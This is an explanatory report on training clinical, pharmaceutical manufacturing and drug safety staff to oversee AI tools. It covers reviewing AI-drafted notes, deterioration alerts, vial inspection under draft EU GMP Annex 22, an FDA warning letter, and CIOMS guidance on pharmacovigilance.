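**Radiologists and pathologists** usually judge the same image or slide as the model, so they often lack the extra information a bedside nurse has. They can still look at earlier images, read the clinical question and search the whole picture. Suppose a chest scan shows a lump that the AI has outlined correctly and a small fracture that it was never built to find. A trainee who agrees with the outline and signs the report misses the fracture and harms the patient, even though the AI's output was correct. A pathologist can make the same mistake by examining only the highlighted part of a slide. Senior staff need this practice too,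 because experience only partly protected radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

**Nurses** need to know what a score predicts and over what period. When a university hospital tried out alerts for pressure ulcers (wounds caused by lying in one position), some nurses at first struggled to tell the risk of an ulcer from the detection of one (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts*, 2026). A nurse who confuses the two may find healthy skin and dismiss an alert that was meant to help keep it healthy. The hospital added preventive measures to its teaching sessions, and a care plan followed for 101 of the 128 patients flagged as at risk.

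Trust in AI alerts varies even within one hospital. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) divides 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital into 26.8% who tended to over-trust AI, 41.0% with balanced trust and 32.2% who resisted it. The resistant nurses also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't show how the nurses behaved or what caused their attitudes. But it suggests that a lecture urging everyone to be more sceptical would be wrong for the third or so who already resist AI.

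Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that some staff had deliberately disabled alarms. Training cannot fix alert fatigue if most alerts are useless.

The phone call in the nurse's exercise matters as much as the examination. The trainer plays a doctor who asks only for the score, and the nurse practises giving her findings, stating what she wants and calling someone more senior if he refuses. She can only practise this if the hospital allows nurses to do it in real life. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), which draws on online forum posts, describes a newborn's discharge that nurses and physicians thought was unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign the paperwork, so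 the nurse manager completed it and the discharge went ahead. The account can't be verified, but more training in recognising danger would not have prevented the failure it describes.

**Hospital pharmacists** may use a model to decide which patients to review first. *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* (2026) recommends risk scores that help pharmacists find the older patients who most need a full medication review. Pharmacists may then never reach the patients at the bottom of the list. In an exercise, a trainer could rank 20 invented patients and put two urgent cases among the last five. One has a kidney result that arrived after the ranking, and the other takes a herbal remedy recorded only in a handwritten note. Anyone who works strictly from the top will miss both. Pharmacists should learn to check for new results and to review a few low-ranked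 patients every day.

**The clinical safety or informatics lead** sees patterns that no single nurse can. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) recommends tracking how many alerts staff receive, how they override them and how long they take to act, as well as treatment changes and patient outcomes. A training exercise could simulate a fault in which alerts on one ward double the night after a software update. The lead has half an hour and only incomplete records to decide whether to suspend the system, what staff will use instead and whom to tell. The trainer then reveals that the update changed the units of one laboratory result.

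In England this role is called the Clinical Safety Officer. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that drafts notes from consultations, tells organisations to appoint one, keep a hazard log and monitor the product independently of its manufacturer. Small practices may struggle to comply. SSLMCs, which advises general practices, considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. Chueng's slides in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* report second-hand that three in four digital tools influencing care in a typical NHS trust do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements.

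**The executive's** decisions determine whether the other five can do their jobs. Inha had 2,906 alerted admissions in a year, or about eight a day, not counting repeat alerts. If each takes 20 minutes to assess (an assumed figure), the hospital needs more than two and a half hours of skilled time a day. In the exercise, the executive must name someone to assess every alert in a sample week, including those at 3 a.m. on Sunday. Any alert without a name is a reason to delay approval, change the threshold or pay for more staff. Park and colleagues describe DeepCARS as working without additional resources, but an executive should weigh that claim against the fact that half of alerted patients got no reassessment or treatment within a day.

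### Reviewing notes that AI has written

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, summary or letter. The draft is usually plausible, and the reviewer has to find what is wrong or missing in it, which is a different task from answering an alert. NHS England warns of gaps in documentation, trouble with some accents and speech disorders, and mistakes about context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

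Omissions deserve particular attention because, as with other AI summaries, they are harder to spot than inventions. For example, a woman with chest pain might tell her doctor that her brother had a blood clot in his lung and mention in passing that she stopped her blood-thinning tablets last week. The draft records the clot in her own medical history and leaves out her remark about the tablets. The doctor may well notice the false history because it is on the page, but has to remember the remark to notice that it is missing.

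A safer routine starts before the draft opens:

1. The doctor lists from memory the facts the note must contain: the main complaint, allergies, changes to medicines, important negative findings, the plan and what the patient should do if things get worse.
2. The doctor compares the list with the draft and adds whatever is missing.
3. Only then does the doctor read the draft for false statements, checking names, doses, left and right, and who had which illness.
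4. If a point is uncertain, the doctor goes back to the transcript or recording, or asks the patient.

The routine works best straight after each consultation, because by the end of a 15-patient clinic the doctor's memory is a poor check on the software. The transcript may also contain words the software misheard, and it can't include a rash that the doctor saw but never mentioned aloud. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether users can review the transcript and how long the supplier keeps the audio. The answers determine whether the last step is possible.

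A hospital can measure how many errors survive review by comparing a sample of recordings with both the drafts and the signed notes. The error rate for drafts alone does not show this. Suppose 200 drafts contain 20 important inventions and 40 important omissions, and reviewers correct 16 of the inventions and 8 of the omissions. The remaining 36 errors enter patients' records. The combined correction rate of 40% would hide the difference between the 80% rate for inventions and the 20% rate for omissions.

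British regulators now rely on this review for some products. In a joint letter of 29 July, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, told hospitals that products intended solely to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft correspondence or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products that support diagnosis or treatment, or that automate clinical actions, remain devices. This changes the earlier position in the scribing guidance, which treated AI summaries as likely to make a product a device.

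Users of a medical device must receive training if the manufacturer has determined that safety depends on it. This requirement doesn't apply to an AI scribe that is not regulated as a medical device, so the hospital has to decide what training its staff need. The hospital also has to watch for updates, because a scribe that begins to suggest treatments may become a device, and reviewing a suggested treatment takes different skills from correcting a note.

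### What current guidance asks hospitals to teach

In the United States, the main document is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the Coalition brings together health systems and technology companies. *RUAIH* recommends training specific to each role and each use of AI. At a minimum, a hospital should define and document how users will receive this training and the relevant information about the system. Staff should also know where to find that information and the hospital's AI policies. The document suggests that hospitals consider teaching everyone general AI literacy.

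On 1 June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification of how hospitals use AI (Joint Commission, 2026). One of its five areas is transparency, education and training. The certification does not validate any AI product. Hackensack Meridian, which in July 2026 became the first health system to earn it, provides both role-specific training and general AI literacy training (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*).

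NHS England's guidance is more concrete, partly because it covers only one kind of product, the AI scribe. It suggests teaching staff how to speak so that the scribe records them correctly, how to get patients' permission, and why they remain responsible for correcting drafts. It also expects organisations to plan retraining for when the scribe is updated. The July letter asks boards to check that staff know the scribe's capabilities and limitations, and lists automation bias among the risks to consider. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, may look for evidence that relevant staff have been trained appropriately.

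Professional bodies put more weight on accountability. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* (2026), the American Nurses Association holds that AI can assist but not replace nursing judgement, and that nurses should be accountable for the outcome. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), critical care nurses regarded accountability for a decision as inseparable from the authority to make it. Hospitals therefore have to give nurses that authority as well as teach them about accountability.

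| Guidance | What staff should learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Proper use and limits of each tool, according to role; where to find information and policies | Voluntary |
| NHS England | How to dictate, obtain permission, and review and correct drafts; what updates change | National guidance for organisations in England |
| American Nurses Association | That nursing judgement and accountability stay with the nurse | Professional position statement |

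Neither the American guidance nor NHS England's sets a test of whether staff catch wrong outputs, so a hospital could follow either one by giving a good slide presentation and recording who attended.

The American Medical Association reported in March 2026 that 81% of 1,342 surveyed physicians used AI in clinical practice, up from 38% in 2023. That figure doesn't measure how many were trained to use it, which could be much lower. For each system, hospitals should record how many active users have trained on the current version and how many have passed a practical test.

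### What to tell patients

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care and how it may use their data. They also recommend that hospitals obtain consent "where and when relevant", which leaves hospitals much discretion.

In England, using an ambient scribe for a patient's own care does not require explicit consent, but transparency is essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). NHS England suggests telling patients, early enough for them to object, what the software records, what it produces, who will use the result and how the organisation will store it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells patients that notes may contain errors and that staff must check them before adding anything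 to the record.

A doctor can explain most of this in a few sentences: the software will listen and draft a note, the doctor will correct it before it enters the record, and the patient may refuse. Staff should practise what they will do after a refusal, because a doctor who has forgotten how to take notes while listening will be tempted to press the patient to agree. Inviting patients to read the finished letter adds a second check by someone who was in the room.

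Deterioration alerts are harder to discuss with the patient, who may be sedated or in shock. A patient in that state cannot challenge an output, so a relative may need to. If a daughter says that her father is not himself, the nurse should assess him again, even if his score is low.

### Reporting incidents

Staff will report AI errors only if they recognise them as incidents. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend treating unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and major declines in performance after an update like other patient safety events, even when nobody is harmed. The hospital logs the event internally and, where appropriate, sends details without patients' identities to an independent body that can look for patterns across hospitals. Problems with regulated devices can also be reported to the FDA. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened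 its own reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

In England, staff report safety concerns through their local incident system, which feeds into the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. They also report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Since some AI scribes are no longer classed as devices, the local system may be the main route for reporting errors in their notes. In the EU, the AI Act will add reporting duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems.

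A report that says only "AI error" is of little use to an investigator. Staff should learn to include:

- the product and, if the screen shows it, the version
- the time, the output and the input data behind it
- what the correct output would have been, and how they know
- what they did in response and what happened to the patient
- whether the same fault could affect other patients now.

Staff should also report errors they catch. Deleting a false diagnosis from a draft protects one patient, but the AI scribe may make the same mistake with another. Staff can't report every correction, so the safety lead should name a few kinds of error that always need a report, such as wrong allergies, wrong doses and text from another patient's consultation.

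Staff rarely report missed cases, because no alert appeared and they don't know that one should have. The safety lead should look up the score that preceded every unexpected cardiac arrest, death or emergency transfer, whether or not anyone suspects the software. At Inha, a review limited to patients with alerts would have missed about 23 cardiac arrests.

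## What must staff in medicine manufacturing be trained to do?

Staff who oversee AI in medicine manufacturing need to learn to control a whole process, because many important errors never appear on any one person's screen. They write down what a model is for, decide how well it must perform, watch for changes and judge what to do with a batch when something goes wrong. The AI Act's high-risk rules are unlikely to cover this work, so most of the training duties come from good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose general rules on personnel already apply. A draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide would add AI-specific duties, but regulators may still change one of its main provisions.

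The European Commission consulted on the draft *Annex 22* between July and October 2025, together with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which aligns the standards of medicine inspectorates in Europe and beyond. The annex covers machine learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they don't go on learning during use, and deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. A neural network that sorts vials can meet both conditions. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the annex would also affect companies outside the EU, because the EU expects anyone who exports medicines there to meet its GMP standards.

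### What the draft would require of people

Clause 2.1 of the draft calls for close cooperation between process experts, quality assurance, data scientists, IT staff and any consultants, from the choice of algorithm to daily operation. They all need adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and an appropriate level of access, though the draft does not define "adequate". Clause 2.2 requires the manufacturer to review the documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model, so a company that buys its inspection system still needs someone who can read a test report.

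Under clause 3.1, a process expert is responsible for the description of the model's intended use and must complete it before acceptance testing starts. The description covers common and rare variations in the inputs, the model's limitations, and inputs that could be wrong or biased. On a vial line, the process expert might know that one supplier's glass has a slight tint and that the product foams after the line has stopped, while a data scientist who has seen only the images would have no reason to ask about either.

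A gap in this description can cause harm that nobody notices for months. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each deviation (a departure from approved procedures or conditions), which the quality team then approved. When Bhandari and the client compared the results by site, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The developers had trained the model on a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model looked for words such as "sterile" and scored events low when it didn't find them. Some of those events should have been rated high risk, but every classification had looked plausible to the people who approved it. The client is anonymous, so nobody can check the account, but using a tool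 beyond its tested purpose is a familiar failure.

Clause 4.3 requires the model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If a company's inspectors catch 95% of defective vials, a model that catches 93% should fail. The company can only make this comparison if it has measured its inspectors' performance, and Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human processes they are automating. Manufacturers probably have better data for visual inspection than for most tasks, because they already test inspectors on known defects. A team that classifies deviations may have to measure its own error rate before it starts using a model.

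Under Clause 8, the system should record which features contributed to each classification during testing, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. A process expert is well placed to do this on a vial line, because they know where cracks tend to start and where the glass catches the light.

Clause 9 calls for a threshold so that the model classifies an item only when this is suitable. When the model's confidence score is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided". The draft does not specify who then decides, but on many lines it will be an operator. The undecided vials will be among the hardest to judge, with faint scratches and half-hidden particles, so practice on obvious defects is poor preparation. Operators should also know that a model can be wrong even when its confidence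 score is high, especially about a defect missing from its training images.

Once the model is in operation, clause 10 puts the model, the system and the whole process under change control. The company must document any change, including a change to the physical objects the model inspects, and evaluate whether to test the model again. It must also monitor the model's performance, which could decline if a lamp dims, and check for drift in the inputs. An operator may be the first to see that a new delivery of stoppers is a darker grey. Training should teach operators that this counts as a change and whom to tell about it.

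### Can a reviewer make up for a less tested model?

Two clauses apply when a person makes a decision with a model's help and the company has reduced its effort to test that model. Clause 3.3 requires the description of intended use to include the operator's responsibility. The company must then monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of this work and may require staff to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how well the company tested the model.

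ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a short trade summary, leaves out the condition about reduced testing, so its readers could think the clauses cover every operator who works with a model. A company could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that it doesn't have to monitor operators who use a well-tested model. General GMP rules would still require those operators to be competent.

Bhandari reads the clauses as letting the company test the model less in exchange for making the person a documented and monitored part of the process. He considers the second part harder, since testing software is familiar work for most teams, while few have had to prove that a human reviewer performs consistently.

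Drapeau is more comfortable with the trade-off. GMP has always relied on people, whose performance varies from day to day, and controls that variation by qualifying them for particular tasks. He compares the review of AI outputs to an aseptic process simulation, in which staff run a sterile filling line with a growth medium in place of the medicine. The simulation tests the people, equipment and room together, and a failure counts against the combination of all three. He would likewise qualify a reviewer for one use of one version of one system, and reassess the qualification when the use, version or system changes.

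This simulation is a good template for testing reviewers, but it does not reduce the need to test the AI model. Microbes that grow in the medium can reveal a failure nobody expected, whereas a test for reviewers contains only the errors somebody thought to include. A company that has barely tested its model has little idea which errors to include.

To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches more than 95% of errors, a company would have to see that reviewer catch 59 planted errors out of 59. It would need to test every reviewer in a similar way and repeat the tests from time to time, because people tire and forget. A test of a frozen model, by contrast, holds for every shift until something changes. Testing the model less may therefore save little work overall.

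Human review can make up for some missing tests if outputs are quick to check and the reviewer has independent evidence. For example, if a model copies temperature readings from a batch record into a summary, a reviewer can compare each number with the original. Review is a poor substitute for testing when errors show up only across many outputs. In Bhandari's case, the quality team approved every classification, which is about as much review as clause 10.5 could demand, and still missed the pattern. Before a company cuts back on testing a model, it should measure whether its reviewers catch the model's errors.

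### Where to put people on a vial line

A hypothetical batch shows how much it matters which vials people check. It contains 100,000 vials, 100 of them defective. The model has 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and operators recheck only the vials it rejects.

| | Defective vials | Good vials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Accepted by the model | 2 | 98,901 | 98,903 |
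| Rejected by the model | 98 | 999 | 1,097 |

Only about 9% of the rejected vials are defective, so the company has a good commercial reason to recheck them and could recover almost 1,000 good vials. But if the operators wrongly release 5% of the defective ones, or about 5 vials, the number of defective vials that pass inspection rises from 2 to about 7.

These operators correctly identify 95% of the defective vials they see, so their own test results would look good. They still can't catch the two defective vials the model missed, because those vials never reach them. Operators in this position can save good vials the model rejected, but they can't make the batch safer, and each defective vial they mistake for a good one goes back into the batch.

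The recheck also affects the comparison in clause 4.3. The model catches 98% of defects and the operators keep 95% of those out, so the whole line catches about 93%. If the old manual inspection caught 95%, the model would meet the criterion even though the new process would catch fewer defects than the old one. Clause 4.3 refers to a model's acceptance criteria, but a manufacturer would be wise to make the same comparison for the whole line.

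Having operators check the accepted vials instead would not solve the problem. At ten seconds a vial, checking all 98,903 would take about 275 hours to find two defects. A random sample of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including either of them. Even if the model deteriorated and missed half of all defects, a sample of that size would have only about a 40% chance of including a missed one. The number of rejects would be little help in detecting the deterioration, because it would fall by only 48, from 1,097 to 1,049, and it commonly varies by about 30 between batches by chance.

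Staff can find such a fault much faster by running vials with known defects through the machine, which is a physical form of the seeded-error test. If the model accepts 50 of 100 defective vials, something is clearly wrong. Operators must mark and count the test vials, because any left on the line could be given to a patient.

The company also has several ways to make the recheck itself safer:

- It can forbid the release of any vial rejected for a suspected crack or particle, and recheck only the vials with suspected cosmetic faults. This works only if the model can tell the two groups apart.
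- It can require two inspectors to agree before a vial goes back. If their mistakes were independent, they would release a defective vial in about one batch out of four. In practice, two inspectors who trained on the same samples may well miss the same faint crack.
- It can throw away every reject. This costs about 1% of the good vials, which may be acceptable for a cheap medicine but not for one in short supply.

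### Training for five roles

In the United States, 21 CFR 211.25 already requires people to have suitable education, training and experience for the functions they perform. Chapter 2 of the EU's GMP guide calls for continuing training that fits each person's duties, with periodic checks that it works in practice. Annex 1, which covers sterile medicines, requires inspectors who examine containers by eye to requalify at least once a year on samples from the manufacturer's own collection of defects. Visual inspection is therefore an example of what monitoring a "manual process" could mean in clause 3.3.

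The last column of this table contains suggestions, which do not come from any rule.

| Role | Duty in draft Annex 22 or existing rules | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Consistent performance, which the company monitors if it has reduced model testing (3.3) | Sort rejected and undecided vials at normal speed, then respond to a simulated fault |
| Process expert | Intended use (3.1) and acceptance criteria (4.2) | List the variations on a familiar line, then compare the list with a year of deviation records |
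| Quality assurance | Cooperation with the other roles throughout (2.1); quality oversight under general GMP | Pick out the changes that need a new model test from a file of ten |
| Data scientist | Independent test data (6), as far as the role includes training or testing the model | Design a test for a new container without reusing any training vials |
| Qualified Person | Certification of each batch under EU law | Decide what to do with a batch after the model fails a check partway through |

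An operator's test, like any test of an overseer, should separately count the defective vials released and the good vials thrown away. It should use the usual lighting and pace, and include some testing near the end of a shift. Operators also need the authority to stop the line, and they should practise using it. Someone who has never stopped a line may hesitate when doing so means losing thousands of vials.

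The process expert has to turn experience into written limits. One way to practise is to work through a case where a good overall result hides a dangerous weakness. Suppose 10 of the 100 defective vials are cracked, and the model catches 8 of those and all 90 of the others. Its overall sensitivity is 98%, but it misses a fifth of the cracked vials. Clause 4.2 allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups, so the expert can require a higher sensitivity for cracks than for scratches. The expert then has to check that the test includes enough cracked vials to support that requirement, and ten are far too few.

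Quality assurance staff need to look across sites, shifts and months as well as at single outputs. In an exercise based on Bhandari's case, they could receive 300 plausible classifications from three sites and have to find the site where nothing ever scores high. They need other skills to review documents drafted by a language model. Drapeau suggests testing, under realistic time pressure, whether a reviewer can detect an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, an altered fact, or a model that has gone beyond its intended use. Each of these tasks has a clear pass or fail, unlike a course objective such as "understands AI risk".

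Data scientists need GMP training even if they know the mathematics well, because habits that are harmless elsewhere can invalidate a test in medicine manufacturing. Under clause 6, nobody who has had access to the test data should train the same model. If a small company can't arrange this, that person may work on the model only together with a colleague who has not had access. Vials used in the final test should generally not have appeared in training. The company must record how many times it has used the test data, because a team that adjusts a model until it passes on the same 200 vials learns little about how it will perform on new ones. Data scientists should also practise explaining results to operators in counts, such as "two defective vials missed per batch", rather than in statistical terms.

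The Qualified Person is the named individual who must certify, before a batch goes on sale in the EU, that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Annex 16 of the GMP guide lets this person rely on the quality system and on work by others, provided there is continuing assurance that this is justified. A Qualified Person should therefore know what evidence to ask for, including changes since the last model test, the results of runs with known defects, any sign of drift, and the number of rejects that operators put back, but need not understand neural networks.

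For example, a model might pass a check using vials with known defects at 08:00 and fail the same check at 16:00. The Qualified Person can't tell when it began to fail, so every vial it accepted in those eight hours is suspect. The sensible decision is to hold those vials until staff have reinspected them by a reliable method. A check at noon could have halved the number of suspect vials, which is a good reason to check more often. In the United States, which has no Qualified Person, the company's quality unit approves or rejects each batch.

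### A warning letter about AI-written records

On 2 April 2026 the FDA published what appears to be its first warning letter to fault a drug maker's use of AI under good manufacturing practice (GMP). The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (FDA, 2026), concerns a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, which determine what a product must contain and how staff must make it. The FDA held that the company violated 21 CFR 211.22(c) by failing to check that these documents were accurate and complied with GMP.

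Inspectors also found that the company had sold products without process validation, the work that shows a process can reliably make an acceptable product. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent never told it. Reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have revealed the omission, which a reviewer could have caught only by already knowing what the law required. Quality staff who review AI-written documents therefore need a separate checklist of requirements that someone qualified has drawn up from the regulations.

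The letter is limited as evidence about AI. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would probably have received a warning letter even if it hadn't used AI. In BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, the lawyer James Boiani calls the letter a traditional enforcement action over weak quality oversight at a company that had replaced people with software. The company has stopped making drugs.

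If it resumes, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent that helps with GMP work. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later said this reviewer must be an expert. The FDA has not answered the article's questions about how much review is enough and whether a company may check less once it has shown that a tool is reliable. Until it does, quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have good reason to check everything, which may use up much of the time the AI saves.

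### The dispute over generative AI

Draft Annex 22 is stricter than the American letter: it says that generative AI and large language models should have no role in critical applications. They may help with other GMP work if qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable. Product specifications determine which product passes, so writing one would probably count as critical. A company could reply that the model's impact is indirect because it only produces a draft and a person decides. Draft Annex 22 does not settle whether human approval can make a critical use non-critical, and much everyday AI use in factories depends on the answer.

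Supporters of the bar can point to how badly language models fit the draft's own controls. Drapeau, who does not defend the bar, sets out four problems:

- A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from the huge body of text on which a vendor trained the model.
- A model's account of its reasons is more generated text, and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability a model gives to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true, so the model may not know when to return "undecided".
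- A vendor can change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing, which defeats change control.

Opponents reply that regulators should judge a use by its risk, whatever the type of model. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the annex clarify that quality risk management, the standard GMP method for matching controls to risks, applies to AI. Medicine makers already control processes that vary, such as tests that use living cells. Requiring identical outputs also does not guarantee safety, because a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time.

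The opponents seem right that variation alone is a weak reason for a ban. The four problems are harder to answer, and training the reviewer solves none of them completely. Even a reviewer trained to compare a draft with its sources can't tell that the vendor has replaced the model, so a contract would have to guarantee notice of such changes.

European regulators are reconsidering the annex's test of whether a model is deterministic. In an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), said that the drafting group would decide whether to change the test. It could instead be based on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks.

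The agency held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts. Several concern guardrails, which are technical controls meant to prevent or contain a model's errors. The agency asked what human oversight a company still needs when it has guardrails, and whether that oversight is enough for accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

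EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics on the open day, including human oversight and accountability. These associations know the practical difficulties, but their members also want to use the technology. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and planned a report on the experts' contributions.

The timetable has slipped slightly. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the agency reported in February 2026 that it had received about 1,300 comments and hoped to finish the annex before 2027. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, gave early 2027 as the publication date. The inspectors' group still planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the later date. In autumn 2026 the annex was still a consultation draft and still included the bar on generative AI.

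## What must drug safety staff be trained to do?

Drug safety staff must learn to check an AI model's record against the original report, because every later step relies on that record. They also need to know how little they can conclude from a sample of a few hundred cases, since companies hope to move from checking every case to checking samples. The EU's pharmacovigilance regulation, Implementing Regulation 520/2012, already requires companies to give drug safety staff initial and continuing training for their roles and to keep records of it.

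### From a report to a signal

A report of harm goes through several steps before it can change what doctors know about a medicine. The last step is the search for signals. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a medicine and an event, and the evidence must be strong enough to investigate.

In an invented example, a doctor reports that a woman started a medicine on 3 March and developed jaundice on 10 March. A language model records the start date as 13 March.

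| Step | What happens | Where AI enters | Effect of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Staff collect the report, judge its urgency and enter the facts | Extracts facts, translates, sorts by urgency | The record shows jaundice three days before the first dose |
| Coding | Staff match the event and the medicine to standard terms, so that "turned yellow" and "jaundice" count as the same event | Suggests or assigns terms | None, so the record looks sound |
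| Duplicate detection | Staff or software look for other reports of the same event in the same patient | Scores how alike two reports are | A hospital pharmacist's report on the same woman gives 3 March, so the two reports look less alike and both may stay |
| Causality assessment | A medical reviewer judges whether the medicine may have caused the event | Predicts the reviewer's answer | The medicine looks innocent because the jaundice came first |
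| Signal detection | Analysts look for events that occur unusually often in reports on one medicine | Ranks combinations for review | One woman may count twice, and one of her two records points away from the medicine |

Given this record, the medical reviewer would be right to reject a link. Only someone who opens the doctor's original report can find the mistake.

CIOMS dates the first real-world use of simple AI in drug safety to the late 1990s, when organisations began to screen large databases for disproportionate reporting. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

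ratio = share of this medicine's reports that mention the event ÷ share of all other medicines' reports that mention it

Suppose 4 of a medicine's 200 reports mention liver failure (2%), compared with 500 of 100,000 reports on other medicines (0.5%), a ratio of 4. A widely used rule requires a ratio of at least 2 and at least three reports, among other conditions, so analysts would get an alert. If the extraction model makes just two errors in the whole database, but both are missed mentions of liver failure in these four reports, the ratio falls to 2 and only two reports remain, which is too few for an alert.

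Duplicate reports can make the link between a drug and a suspected side effect look stronger or weaker than it is. CIOMS describes a regulator whose software had screened more than 30 million past reports for duplicates by July 2025 and handles about 8,000 new ones a day. In an early test, the software found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological medicines. Later versions did much better. Nobody can review all the output, and the regulator did not yet have a solid plan for checking its quality in routine use. Signal analysts should therefore read the underlying reports before they rely on a count.

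### Matching the checks to the risk

The CIOMS report came out on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. It is a non-binding consensus document by experts from regulators, companies and universities. Julie Durand of EMA describes it as a broad framework rather than a detailed technical guide. The draft received more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations, according to Durand (2025) in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*.

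Its chapter on risk borrows a matrix from draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025. A company separately rates the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Risk rises with either rating. The examples in this version are invented.

| | Little influence | Great influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious consequence** | In between: the model suggests a cause, and a physician assesses the whole case | Highest risk: the model discards reports that no analyst will ever see |
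| **Minor consequence** | Lowest risk: the model drafts a polite reminder to a reporter, and staff edit it | In between: the model sorts an archive that staff rarely use |

A company can easily underestimate a model's influence because a person reviews every output. If that person accepts nearly every output without opening the source, the model's outputs determine the decisions. The company should therefore base its rating of the model's influence on a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

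Chapter 4 of the report says that some human oversight is always necessary, and that a company should use a risk assessment to justify any major process that lacks it. The amount of checking should match the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. A model can also pass cases it handles poorly to a specialist. When the company changes the model, staff should first check the kinds of case the change affects.

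In the same chapter, CIOMS asks companies to teach staff what the software does in the background, where its outputs are known to need review, and how to judge them critically. It suggests joint training for drug safety staff, data scientists and quality assurance staff. Developers also need to learn how drug safety works, and quality assurance staff need to learn how companies validate AI. CIOMS wants companies to evaluate this training but sets no pass mark in the chapter. It also cites the AI Act's duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy, which the EU has since softened.

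Section 5.4 deals with systems that support a human decision, and here CIOMS recommends testing the person and the model together. It admits that drug safety has little experience of such tests, and several things make them hard:

- People differ in skill and in how they like to work, so a result from one reviewer may not hold for another.
- Experts already know which past signals turned out to be real, so nobody can test them fairly on famous cases.
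- If the aim is for the team to do better than experts, the experts' own answers cannot serve as the standard.

For a model that extracts facts, the section suggests asking whether people can readily spot its errors and whether people using the model do better than people working manually. A company can test both by deliberately planting errors and including a comparison group that works without AI.

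EMA plans to publish its own guidance, as questions and answers on AI in pharmacovigilance, with a public consultation expected in the second quarter of 2027. Until that guidance is out, companies have EMA's September 2024 reflection paper. According to CIOMS, that paper allows a more flexible approach to AI in drug safety than in some other areas, but makes the company responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting each model's performance.

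### A language model that fills in case forms

The drug company that tried GPT-4 for case intake, with staff checking every extraction, also measured how much work this left for staff. It timed four experienced professionals, randomly assigned to fill in forms either from scratch or with the model's answers already entered.

CIOMS reports that the model saved an estimated 39% of the time per case, or about 20 minutes, so a case would have taken about 51 minutes by hand and about 31 with the model. The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4 (about 3.5%) needed correction.

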